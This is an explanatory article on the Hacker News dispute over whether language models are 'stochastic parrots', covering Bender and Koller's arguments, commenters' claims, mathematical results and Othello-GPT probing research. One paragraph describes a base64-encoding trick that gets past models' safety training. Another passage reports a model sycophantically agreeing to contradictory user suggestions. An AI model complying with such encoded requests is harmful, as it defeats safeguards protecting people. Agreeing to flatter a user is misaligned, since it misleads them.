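# Hacker News and the dispute over whether language models are "stochastic parrots" or understand

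## What is the dispute, and where does the phrase "stochastic parrot" come from?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and often trained further. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. People disagree over whether these systems understand anything. Some say an LLM only predicts words and call it "just autocomplete". Others argue that nothing could predict text so well, on so many subjects, without some kind of understanding. The sceptics' best-known label, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 research paper, and programmers have argued over it for years on the discussion site Hacker News.

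A thread from June 2026 shows both positions. A user called laweijfmvo had listed the 2021 paper's warnings, starting with the claim that LLMs would seem fluent without understanding language. Another user, gwbas1c, replied by describing an incident at work in which an AI had added an input to some code and given it a name that meant the opposite of what it did. gwbas1c wrote that with "more understanding of language" the AI would probably have suggested a better name. JamesSwift replied that doing a job badly differs from being unable to do it well, and bet that the model would spot the problem if asked, though neither user reported asking it. When gwbas1c complained of wanting a trusted assistant and getting a sycophant, JamesSwift answered that this was a criticism of the model's personality, not its understanding.

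### How Hacker News works

The startup investor Y Combinator runs Hacker News. Users submit links, vote on them and comment underneath. Replies appear below the comments they answer, so one thread can contain dozens of separate arguments. According to the site's FAQ, the software ranks a story by dividing its points by a power of the time since submission, so a newer story ranks above an older one with the same points. It ranks comments the same way. Users' flags, moderators' decisions and software that demotes overheated discussions also move stories and comments down the page. Users with enough karma, roughly the total of the votes on their posts, can vote comments down as well as up. The top comments in a thread therefore reflect the preferences of the users who voted and aren't a survey of programmers' opinion.

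Programmers have particular reason to argue about LLMs because the models write code, and code gives quick evidence of success or failure. The evidence is mixed. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper described how Claude found a screenshot of a crashed video game on her computer, read the error message and repaired the code while she did other work. A reader replied that using an Anthropic model to add a major feature to a project had been "at best break-even", because subtle bugs took so long to find.

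### Predicting the next token

The basic training task is next-token prediction. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). In a simplified example, the text is "The cat sat on the" and only three tokens could follow: "mat" with probability 0.6, "floor" with 0.3 and "sofa" with 0.1. The training document continues with "floor". The usual penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so here it is −ln(0.3), or about 1.20. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make "floor" slightly more likely in that context. If its probability rose to 0.4, the penalty would fall to about 0.92. Repeating this process over an enormous body of text produces a base model.

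To generate text, software picks one token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it always picked the most likely token, it would write "mat" every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it writes "mat" about six times in ten and "floor" about three. This random draw is the "stochastic" part, since the word means governed by chance. A setting called temperature makes the odds more or less even. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

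A base model makes a poor assistant. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a base model from 2019, it continued "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training. They train it on instructions followed by suitable responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that succeed at a task. Suppose a model gets a sum right in two attempts out of ten. If a checker rewards only the right answers, training makes the tokens in those answers more likely, even if the wrong answer was more common in the original text. The model's probabilities then no longer estimate only how a document would continue.

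Piper concludes in The Argument that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. The same sceptical reader objected that all LLMs are, at every stage, and that later training only shifts the predictions. The reader is right about the output step, because a post-trained model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But the two sides are arguing about what computation produces those probabilities, which that description does not specify. Piper goes too far in crediting post-training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour. She compares a small, old base model with a large, recent chatbot, so she cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

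### The octopus on the cable

The academic argument behind the phrase came a year earlier. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. (Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.) Their argument depends heavily on how they define form and meaning. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can be used to evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open, so a body of text contains the expressions but not the intents.

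In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O handles small talk well, because that requires only coherent text. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same kinds of messages as "mango" and "nail", but could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It replies with something B used to say, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, since she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and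 begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message as a prompt, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

A second example is a hypothetical model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller admit that this test is absurdly unfair, and they use it to show that the training data never contained the information needed to pass.

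They argue that more text would not help, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This is the weakest step in their argument, because it assumes that O can only memorise. If O had worked out from the messages a compact model of how ropes and sticks behave, it could answer questions it had never seen. Whether training on sequences can produce such a model is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it with Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello.

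The argument is also narrower than many people who cite it suppose. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on tasks that carry information beyond form. They concede that GitHub's code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have partial grounding, a connection between words and the things or actions they refer to. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its programs run correctly provides much the same kind of signal. Bender and Koller's conclusion therefore applies to a pure base model, and extending it to a post-trained one takes a further argument.

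### The paper and its warnings

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is mainly about the drawbacks of ever larger language models, but it also draws on the distinction between form and meaning. Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper, documented in the press coverage on Bender's *Stochastic Parrots* page. Google treated her exit as a resignation, but her co-authors call it a firing.

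"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines the phrase late, after discussing why machine text seems coherent. It argues that people interpret language by modelling whoever produced it, even when nobody did. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Bender and colleagues deny that the text rests on any communicative intent, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind. They cite experimental evidence such as a test described by Bender and Koller, in which the accuracy of Google's BERT model on a reasoning task fell to chance once researchers added negated versions of the examples. BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. For larger models,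 their claim rests on the theoretical argument.

Most of the warnings would stand even if that argument failed. The paper's warning about bias starts with whose writing gets into the training data. GPT-2's data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the bias worse. One dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly sexual ones, and so lost writing by LGBTQ communities.

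Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure included an automated search for the best network design, so the figure overstates the emissions from an ordinary training run of the same model. They also argue that it is unfair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to bear the effects of climate change while companies build the models mainly for English. That argument does not depend on the estimate.

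"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns of "documentation debt", which arises when a dataset is undocumented and has grown too large to document afterwards. It recommends collecting only as much data as the budget allows to be documented properly.

The last warning is that readers trust fluent text because they assume someone accountable wrote it, when there may be no such person. Extremists could use generated text to fill recruitment forums with invented supporters. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". No large language model was involved, but fluent errors pose the same danger.

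Hacker News users separate these claims. In the June 2026 thread, JamesSwift disagreed with the warning about understanding, partly agreed with the one about bias, and agreed with the one about environmental harm. Another user, tptacek, pointed out that people were scoring a summary that is organized differently from the paper.

### An early critic who accepted the parrot

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language processing, published *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021) within days of the paper's final version. He endorsed most of the content but objected to framing it as a criticism of model size. He wrote that "not a single criticism" in the paper is about size, although its title is a question about whether language models can be too big. Small models can also be wasteful, biased and opaque. He did not object to the label itself, writing that "Smaller models are also stochastic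 parrots".

Goldberg overstated the case. Bender and colleagues do raise a concern about size when they report that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller ones to attacks that extract personal information from the training data. One of Goldberg's readers added that a model with 100 parameters would be far easier to interpret than GPT-3.

His other complaint, a political one, was that the authors want models to reflect the world as it should be and never acknowledge the alternative of modelling language as people use it. He argued that a model that had never been trained on slurs could not recognise abuse. Several readers replied that the paper describes risks and does not prescribe such a model. The paper supports them on slurs, since it objects to crude word filters partly because they remove writing in which people reclaim slurs.

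### What Bender says the phrase meant

In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender (2026) recalls that people first used the phrase to refer to the paper, that the paper's readers then applied it to LLMs, and that eventually "the phrase outran the paper". She denies ever saying that "AI" is a stochastic parrot, since she rejects "AI" as a description of any technology. She also objects to "just a stochastic parrot", because "just" places a model low on some scale. She adds that few people were using language models to generate text when she and her colleagues wrote the paper in the autumn of 2020.

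On 30 June 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published Gwendolyn Rak's interview with Bender, "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'", and Hacker News users argued over it in July. Bender said she had wanted to show people outside the field what these systems do, rather than insult the systems or the people who like them. Some commenters replied that "parroting" is never a compliment. Bender's intention matters less to the dispute than the 2021 paper's description of language models as working without any reference to meaning.

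Her co-author Mitchell (2026) defends the metaphor on other grounds in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. Mitchell says it was designed to name a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent machine is intelligent. That is a sound warning against judging by fluency, but it doesn't address claims based on a working program or a solved problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reread the paper closely in October because the analogy had become "increasingly contested".

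The press has helped spread the versions Bender disowns. Her *Media* page, where she lists her interviews, includes a Swiss broadcast from July 2025 whose French title attributes to her the claim that AI is a stochastic parrot with no capacity for reasoning. An Italian newspaper headline from March 2023 describes her as calling ChatGPT "soltanto un pappagallo" (only a parrot). Editors write headlines, so neither proves what she said.

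## What do Hacker News commenters argue, and how well do the arguments hold up?

Five arguments recur in these threads. Sceptics point to how the models work, the limits of text and the models' elementary errors. Their opponents point to what the models can do and how people talk. All five arguments appear in both the August 2025 thread about *LLMs aren't world models* (2025), an essay by a programmer who comments as yosefk, and the July 2026 thread about Bender's interview with IEEE Spectrum.

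### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who calls an LLM "just autocomplete" may mean any of these:

| Claim about | What the speaker believes | Can evidence test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train LLMs only to predict text | Yes: true of a base model, false of a post-trained one |
| Mechanism | The network only matches words by how often they occur together | Yes, by examining and altering its internal activations |
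| Ability | An LLM cannot solve a problem unless its training text contains the answer | Yes, with new problems |
| Meaning | The words refer to nothing as far as the model is concerned | Partly, once people agree on what would count as referring |
| Consciousness | An LLM has no experiences | Not with any agreed test |

People can accept a claim about how language models work but reject one about their abilities. For example, a commenter in July 2026 called "glorified autocomplete" technically accurate but a vast underestimate of what LLMs can do.

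Bender and Koller's 2020 paper made claims about both ability and meaning. In a 2025 thread about an essay that declared the "stochastic parrot" view dead, the user gwern pointed out that the paper had made a testable prediction. GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". Larger base models could soon do such sums, so the prediction was wrong, but the paper's claim about meaning doesn't depend on it.

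### "We know how it works"

One commenter in the July 2026 thread said LLMs clearly repeat patterns without comprehension, because "there is no facility for comprehension in their formulation". Another compared people who believe LLMs understand to someone who hears a full explanation of how a car works, from the fuel to the axles, and still suspects there is some magic between the parts.

The comparison with a car fails because engineers designed each part of the car to do a known job. An LLM's developers design the network's layout and training procedure, but training then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose. A developer can list all the multiplications behind an answer without knowing what they accomplish together.

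yosefk has a more careful version. Nothing in the training task compels an LLM to learn about the world, since knowing where the chess pieces are would help it only slightly to predict the text of chess games. When a model does learn such things, yosefk calls them "happy accidents". But this concedes that the mechanism permits a model of the world. It also applies mainly to base models. As another commenter noted in July 2026, reinforcement learning rewards something other than resemblance to the original text. If the reward depends on a correct answer, whatever computation produces correct answers is no accident.

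Some commenters are wrong about how language models choose words. In a thread from the time of GPT-4, one wrote that an LLM picks each word because it is on average the most common one in the training text. Another user tested this by asking ChatGPT for a sentence in which each word was very unlikely to follow the one before. It produced "Dogs swimming beautifully reads soft under Wednesday during sky oranges". As the user complained, "Dogs swimming" is an ordinary pair, but a program that always chose the most common next word would not have written "under Wednesday".

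In the 2025 thread, jrmg made the related argument that without random sampling the same input always gives the same output, so the model is "in effect, a lookup table". red75prime replied that anything we can reason about rigorously can be written as a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token prompts. No network can store that many rows, so it has to compute its answers from something far more compact. The argument from mechanism therefore proves very little about understanding. To find out what the compact thing is, researchers have to look inside the network, as they have done with networks trained on board games.

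### "Text is not the world"

In the August 2025 thread, bithive123 wrote that symbols only represent things and that "you can't get wet in the word 'water'". exe34 answered that a map isn't the territory either, which is what makes it a map. pron added that the question is whether an LLM can form a map similar to the one in our heads.

habitue tried to show that it can, citing the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory by which an object's relations to all other objects determine what it is. If text records the relations between words, a model could recover the structure from text. BobbyJo gave a practical example: people mention neighbouring countries together more often than distant ones, so text carries information about geography.

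However, the theorem fixes an object only up to isomorphism, meaning that two things with the same pattern of relations count as the same. With a table of the distances between a hundred unnamed towns, you can draw an accurate map, but you can't tell which way is north, whether the map is a mirror image, or which dot is the town you are standing in. You need information from outside the table to work those out. Similarly, relations between words can supply the structure of a world model, but they don't by themselves connect it to the world. Bender and Koller made this point with their example of the octopus on the cable.

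Current systems do have some contact. A commenter in July 2026 objected that the octopus no longer resembles a coding agent, an LLM that runs commands on a computer. The agent writes a command, the computer executes it, and the agent uses the error message in its next attempt. Developers train later models on records of this work. The commenter compared this to an octopus that has spent years in the conversation, learning from the results of its own messages. The commenter also asked whether a human programmer had really observed `sed`, a text-editing command, any more than the model had.

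For `sed` the answer may well be no, because the command takes in text and puts out text. Programs, chess games and proofs consist of symbols, so a system confined to symbols can work with them directly. Water and bottle caps don't, and habitue conceded that people rarely write down how hard to twist a cap and that an LLM will have only a rough idea of it. In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, a thread from February 2026, D-Machine argued that language is only partly a model of the world, since much of language is convention, persuasion, fantasy or error. naasking agreed up to a point, and thought that LLMs have "degenerate world models" full of inconsistencies and holes. That seems a fair description of what a system would learn from text alone. The argument shows that some knowledge is hard to get from text, and that which knowledge is hard to get depends on the subject.

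### "It can't even count letters"

AyyEye wrote in August 2025 that LLMs cannot count the Bs in "blueberry", so "they clearly don't have any world model whatsoever". Commenters usually reply that tokenization explains the error. Software splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number before the model receives it. If "blueberry" becomes "blue" and "berry", the model receives two numbers that contain no letters, so to count the Bs it must have learned separately how each token is spelled. astrange illustrated the problem by asking how many n's there are in 日本. The answer is two, because the word is pronounced "nihon", but the characters don't show that. Even yosefk, a sceptic, excuses these mistakes.

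Tokenization does not fully explain the miscounts. vrighter pointed out that models sometimes spell a word out with one token per letter and still miscount. The failure was also more recent than some users supposed. andyjohnson0 asked GPT-5 the question and got the right answer, two, but others had reproduced the error on the same model days earlier.

yosefk's own examples are better. The first is chess. Playing weak moves that rarely appear in books, yosefk found that an LLM lost track of the board by move 9 or 10, and in the first of two games it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. rpdillon replied that human amateurs make illegal moves too, perhaps two in a thousand even after hundreds of hours of play. yosefk had just dismissed a network that made legal moves 99.8% of the time as lacking a basic model of chess. An accuracy of 99.8% is exactly two illegal moves in a thousand.

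*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports results from ChessBench, a test of how well LLMs play chess. In July 2026 the best model on ChessBench had a rating of 1149, roughly that of a casual player, and forfeited up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves. jonathan takes this as proof that the model has no adequate picture of the board, but rpdillon's error rate of 0.2% per move would produce almost as many forfeits. If a player makes 40 moves at that rate, the chance of at least one illegal move is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 7.7%.

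Weaker results on the same test are harder to dismiss. Claude Opus chose a legal move only 8% of the time, and 73% of the time when it was given a list of the legal moves. jonathan presents the jump as evidence that the model cannot work out the legal moves itself. That is probably part of the explanation, but the model still failed 27% of the time with the list, so it has some other problem as well, perhaps in following the instructions. The post's summary also calls for some caution because Claude wrote it after being argued out of its first position. The results also predate the models of autumn 2026.

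yosefk's second example concerns image editing. When a painting program puts a partly transparent layer over an opaque one, the resulting colour is αA + (1 − α)B, where A is the upper colour, B the lower and α the upper layer's opacity. An LLM told yosefk that no formula was involved. In a longer exchange, yosefk suggested that blending might not be associative, meaning that the result might depend on how the layers are grouped, and also that drawing programs save time by merging layers in advance. The LLM agreed with both. Yet with layer 6 of 10 selected, such a program merges layers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10, and with layer 5 selected it merges 1 to 4 and 6 to 10. If grouping mattered, the picture would change whenever the artist clicked on another layer. The LLM gave way when yosefk pointed this out.

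Quirks of spelling don't explain that failure. It may come from a tendency to agree with the user, as yosefk allows, but a model that agrees to two conflicting suggestions has still failed to work out what they imply. Several commenters complained that the essay didn't say which model had made which mistake. This matters because when red75prime tried the blending question on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, the smaller one failed and the larger one succeeded.

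Sometimes an error is evidence against the conclusion a commenter draws from it. A commenter in July 2026 noted that people can get past many models' safety training by writing a request in base64, an encoding that turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=", and concluded, "Just word matching...no real understanding". But a system that only matched words would find no familiar words in the encoded request, and the model has to decode the request to comply with it. The trick shows that the safety training didn't carry over to a new form of the same request.

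An error shows that a particular language model lacked a reliable method for a particular task. A sceptic would need to find failures across the subject to show that the language model has no internal model of it at all, including failures on versions of the task where neither tokenization nor a tendency to flatter the user could explain the error.

### "It does things that require understanding"

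On the opposite side, one commenter in July 2026 thought it obvious that LLMs understand what they write, since "otherwise they would not be capable of doing things they routinely do". Another replied that expert systems, older programs that follow hand-written rules, understand nothing and could do the same things with enough work from their developers. The claim that they could do the same things is speculation, because nobody has built an expert system with anything like an LLM's range. But the second commenter is right that good performance doesn't prove understanding, since a program can perform well because its developers understood the subject and wrote their understanding into it.

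The philosopher John Searle made the same point with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages perfectly by following written rules. Searle concluded that following rules isn't understanding. In the 2025 thread, kentonv gave the standard reply, that the system of man and rules understands Chinese even if the man does not. Testing the man's answers couldn't settle the dispute, because Searle stipulates that they are perfect.

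The August 2025 thread had a more productive exchange. LLMs had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with new problems each year. libraryofbabel took this to show "a pretty good world model of mathematics", and accused yosefk of cherry-picking failures. yosefk accepted that a failure can't disprove a success, "but it can disprove a theory of how this success is achieved". This is right, because a child who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 but cannot work out 8 × 7 has memorised a fact without grasping multiplication. As an alternative explanation for the Olympiad results, simiones suggested that the problems could have been reworkings of problems in the training data, or that the developers could have trained the model on very similar ones.

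By autumn 2026, that explanation had become much harder to defend. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, announced that an internal model had produced a large set of results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 attempted. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% of the 372 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

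On 18 October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and for how long. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the well-known Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures. It depends on a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI had a Lean version the next day.

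杨 also describes a result that bears even more directly on the "stochastic parrot" claim. OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard class of logic problems grows exponentially with their size. Researchers had generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it. If the system had repeated the prevailing view in its training text, it would have output that the hypothesis was true.

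These proofs refute the claim about ability, because they show that LLMs can solve problems whose answers nobody had written down. In July, a commenter had asked for a non-trivial discovery that didn't follow obviously from reading the literature, and the proofs meet most of that test. The commenter wrote that Bender and her co-authors would have to respond to such a discovery by explaining whether science needs anything more than a sufficiently advanced parrot.

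A sceptic can still call the proofs recombination. One in the June 2026 thread about the 2021 paper's warnings argued that LLMs have shown that proving theorems never required understanding. Another commenter called this "circular logic" because the sceptic had already decided that LLMs cannot understand, so whatever they do must not need understanding. If no achievement could count as evidence of understanding, the claim is no longer about ability, and its defender has to say what else understanding consists of. Reliance on earlier work doesn't settle the matter either. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it, but the same question arises about almost every human proof.

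The models are much less impressive at ordinary research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models averaged 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included newer models and the top two on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

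Part of the difference is probably that proofs are easier to check than research plans. Suppose a model's attempt at a proof succeeds one time in twenty. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and a proof checker can identify a correct one. No comparable tool can identify a good research plan, so a weak one can go unnoticed. But repetition on a vast scale can't fully explain the mathematical results. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they think rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. Epoch's results show that current models fall short at some professional work, but not that an LLM can only repeat what it has read.

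### "People are parrots too"

parpfish wrote in the 2025 thread that there was never compelling proof that people are anything more than stochastic parrots, and that the debate is really about "wanting to feel special". As a guess about motives this proves nothing. As a challenge it is useful, because a sceptic who dismisses LLMs for producing one word after another has to explain why people, who also speak one word at a time, are different.

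AndrewDucker answered that people plan ahead and form concepts before they put them into words. The essay under discussion had already cited Anthropic research in which a model writing a poem selected a rhyme before it reached the end of the line. Planning is therefore a poor way to distinguish people from models, although planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning a career.

A better argument is that people speak because they need something. In the GPT-4-era thread, a commenter gave the example "Pass me the salt". A person says this because they have food in front of them and want salt, while an LLM can produce the same words without either. In July 2026, another commenter quoted St Augustine's account of learning to speak. He was already trying to make his wishes known by cries and gestures, and he learned words by watching adults name things and point to them. On this account, children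 have something to say before they have the words. int_19h objected that need and prediction are compatible, because needs might explain why people evolved speech, and the brain might still produce it by predicting the next word. That is possible, but nobody in the thread gave evidence that the brain works this way.

Other commenters pointed to thought without language. People walk without being able to say which muscles they use, and animals used tools and found their way around long before anyone spoke. This is good evidence that human minds do much more than produce words, and so against the claim that people are only parrots. It is weaker evidence that LLMs lack understanding. Someone who has never walked can still understand a great deal about walking, so lacking a bodily skill doesn't by itself rule out the understanding that words express.

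## Does Othello-GPT show that a language model can model the world?

Bender and Koller argued that their octopus could not learn meaning from patterns in the messages, however good it was at spotting them. To test how much a network can learn from sequences alone, researchers need a world small enough to check every fact about it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose the board game Othello. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves and then searched it for a world model of the board. A world model is an internal representation of how a domain is arranged or changes, which the network uses to produce its output.

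Two people play Othello on an 8×8 grid with black and white discs. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each occupied square.

### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token (the four centre squares are full from the start). Each game was a sequence of tokens such as "E3, D3, C5", and the network learned to predict the next move. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no information that E3 lies next to E4. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random, and another on championship games between people, from a collection of about 140,000.

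On new games, the first-choice move of the network trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02%.

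But legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time without tracking the board. Random guessing fails in Othello, but a method simpler than tracking the board might still work.

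### Reading the board with a probe

As the network processes a game, each of its eight layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from those numbers, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations. Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Their nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

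The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper) explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* why this didn't impress her. The activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board from that list. In that case the probe, rather than Othello-GPT, would be computing the board. The comparison with an untrained network only partly answers her objection, since a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier to read.

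### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations that seem to represent a square and check whether the predicted moves change to match. Changing unused information would not produce the right new moves.

Suppose a game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays E3, which turns E4 black. White now has three legal moves: D3, F3 and F5. If E4 were still white, F3 would be illegal, and C4, E2 and E6 would be legal. An experimenter who changes the network's representation of E4 from black to white, without changing the list of moves, therefore knows exactly which predictions should change.

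Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of this kind. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the altered board, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer because the network tended to restore the original disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 tests, on boards that no legal game can reach, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

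### "Mine" and "theirs"

The failure of the linear probes remained a puzzle until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is.

The discs on E4 and D4 in the game above show the difference. After Black plays E3, both discs are black and White is to move, so both are "theirs". White then plays D3, which turns D4 white but leaves E4 black. It is now Black's turn, so E4 is "mine" although its colour hasn't changed, and D4 is still "theirs".

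Suppose the network stores two numbers: r, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and t, which is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if r × t = 1 and white if r × t = −1. A linear probe cannot multiply r by t, so its score for "black" has to be ar + bt + c, with fixed numbers a, b and c. The score must be positive in both black cases, (r, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative in both white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the two black scores add up to 2c, and so do the two white scores, so c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

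A linear probe for colour could therefore find the empty squares but would have to guess the colour of the rest. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so it should score around 77% (53 + 47/2). In the two studies, the linear colour probes peaked at 75% and 80%. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues' linear probes reached 99.6%.

A weighted sum is too simple to replay a game of Othello, so this result removed Melanie Mitchell's objection. She reports that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. The result also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

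They also found that the network's internal board does not fully explain its moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often towards the end. Simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. Changing the internal board still changed the moves in late positions, so the network probably uses more than one method.

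### "It plays plays"

Hacker News users were citing the experiment by early 2023. hzay used it to answer the description of language models as "autocomplete", pointing out that when researchers changed the board stored in the network, its next move changed to match. hzay concluded that "autocomplete models are developing internal representations of real world concepts", and added, "Or so it seems." stevenhuang speculated that LLMs might have stumbled on a structure underlying intelligence. A network that predicts legal Othello moves provides no evidence for that.

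In another thread, a commenter accepted that the network had found a model of the game but denied that the network could use this model. The commenter argued that an LLM can only repeat uses it has already encountered, so it cannot invent a strategy: "GPT does not play games, it plays plays." Someone replied that the training games were random and the network had no information that Othello has a winner.

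The experiment contradicts part of the objection. No training game contained the unreachable boards, so the network had no examples of play on them to repeat, yet it predicted the legal moves almost perfectly. It applied what it had learned to new positions. The experiment doesn't test the claim about strategy, because Li and colleagues measured only whether moves were legal.

A chess study also cited on Hacker News comes closer to testing strategy. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on 16 million human games, one character at a time. The network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, the rate that yosefk had thought too low to show a basic model of chess. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the network's internal board, 92% of its moves were legal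 on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the intervention. Some moves were still illegal, partly because the deletion also blurred other pieces on the internal board.

The network beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish in 64% of games. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying old games. Karvonen also found that the network's activations encoded an estimate of the players' skill, and used it to change how well the network played. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7% of the time. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised that to 43.2%. Random moves resemble weak play, so the network had probably been predicting weak replies. These results are evidence against the idea that the network simply repeats the most familiar move, though beating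 a weak opponent doesn't require a new strategy.

### One model or a bag of rules?

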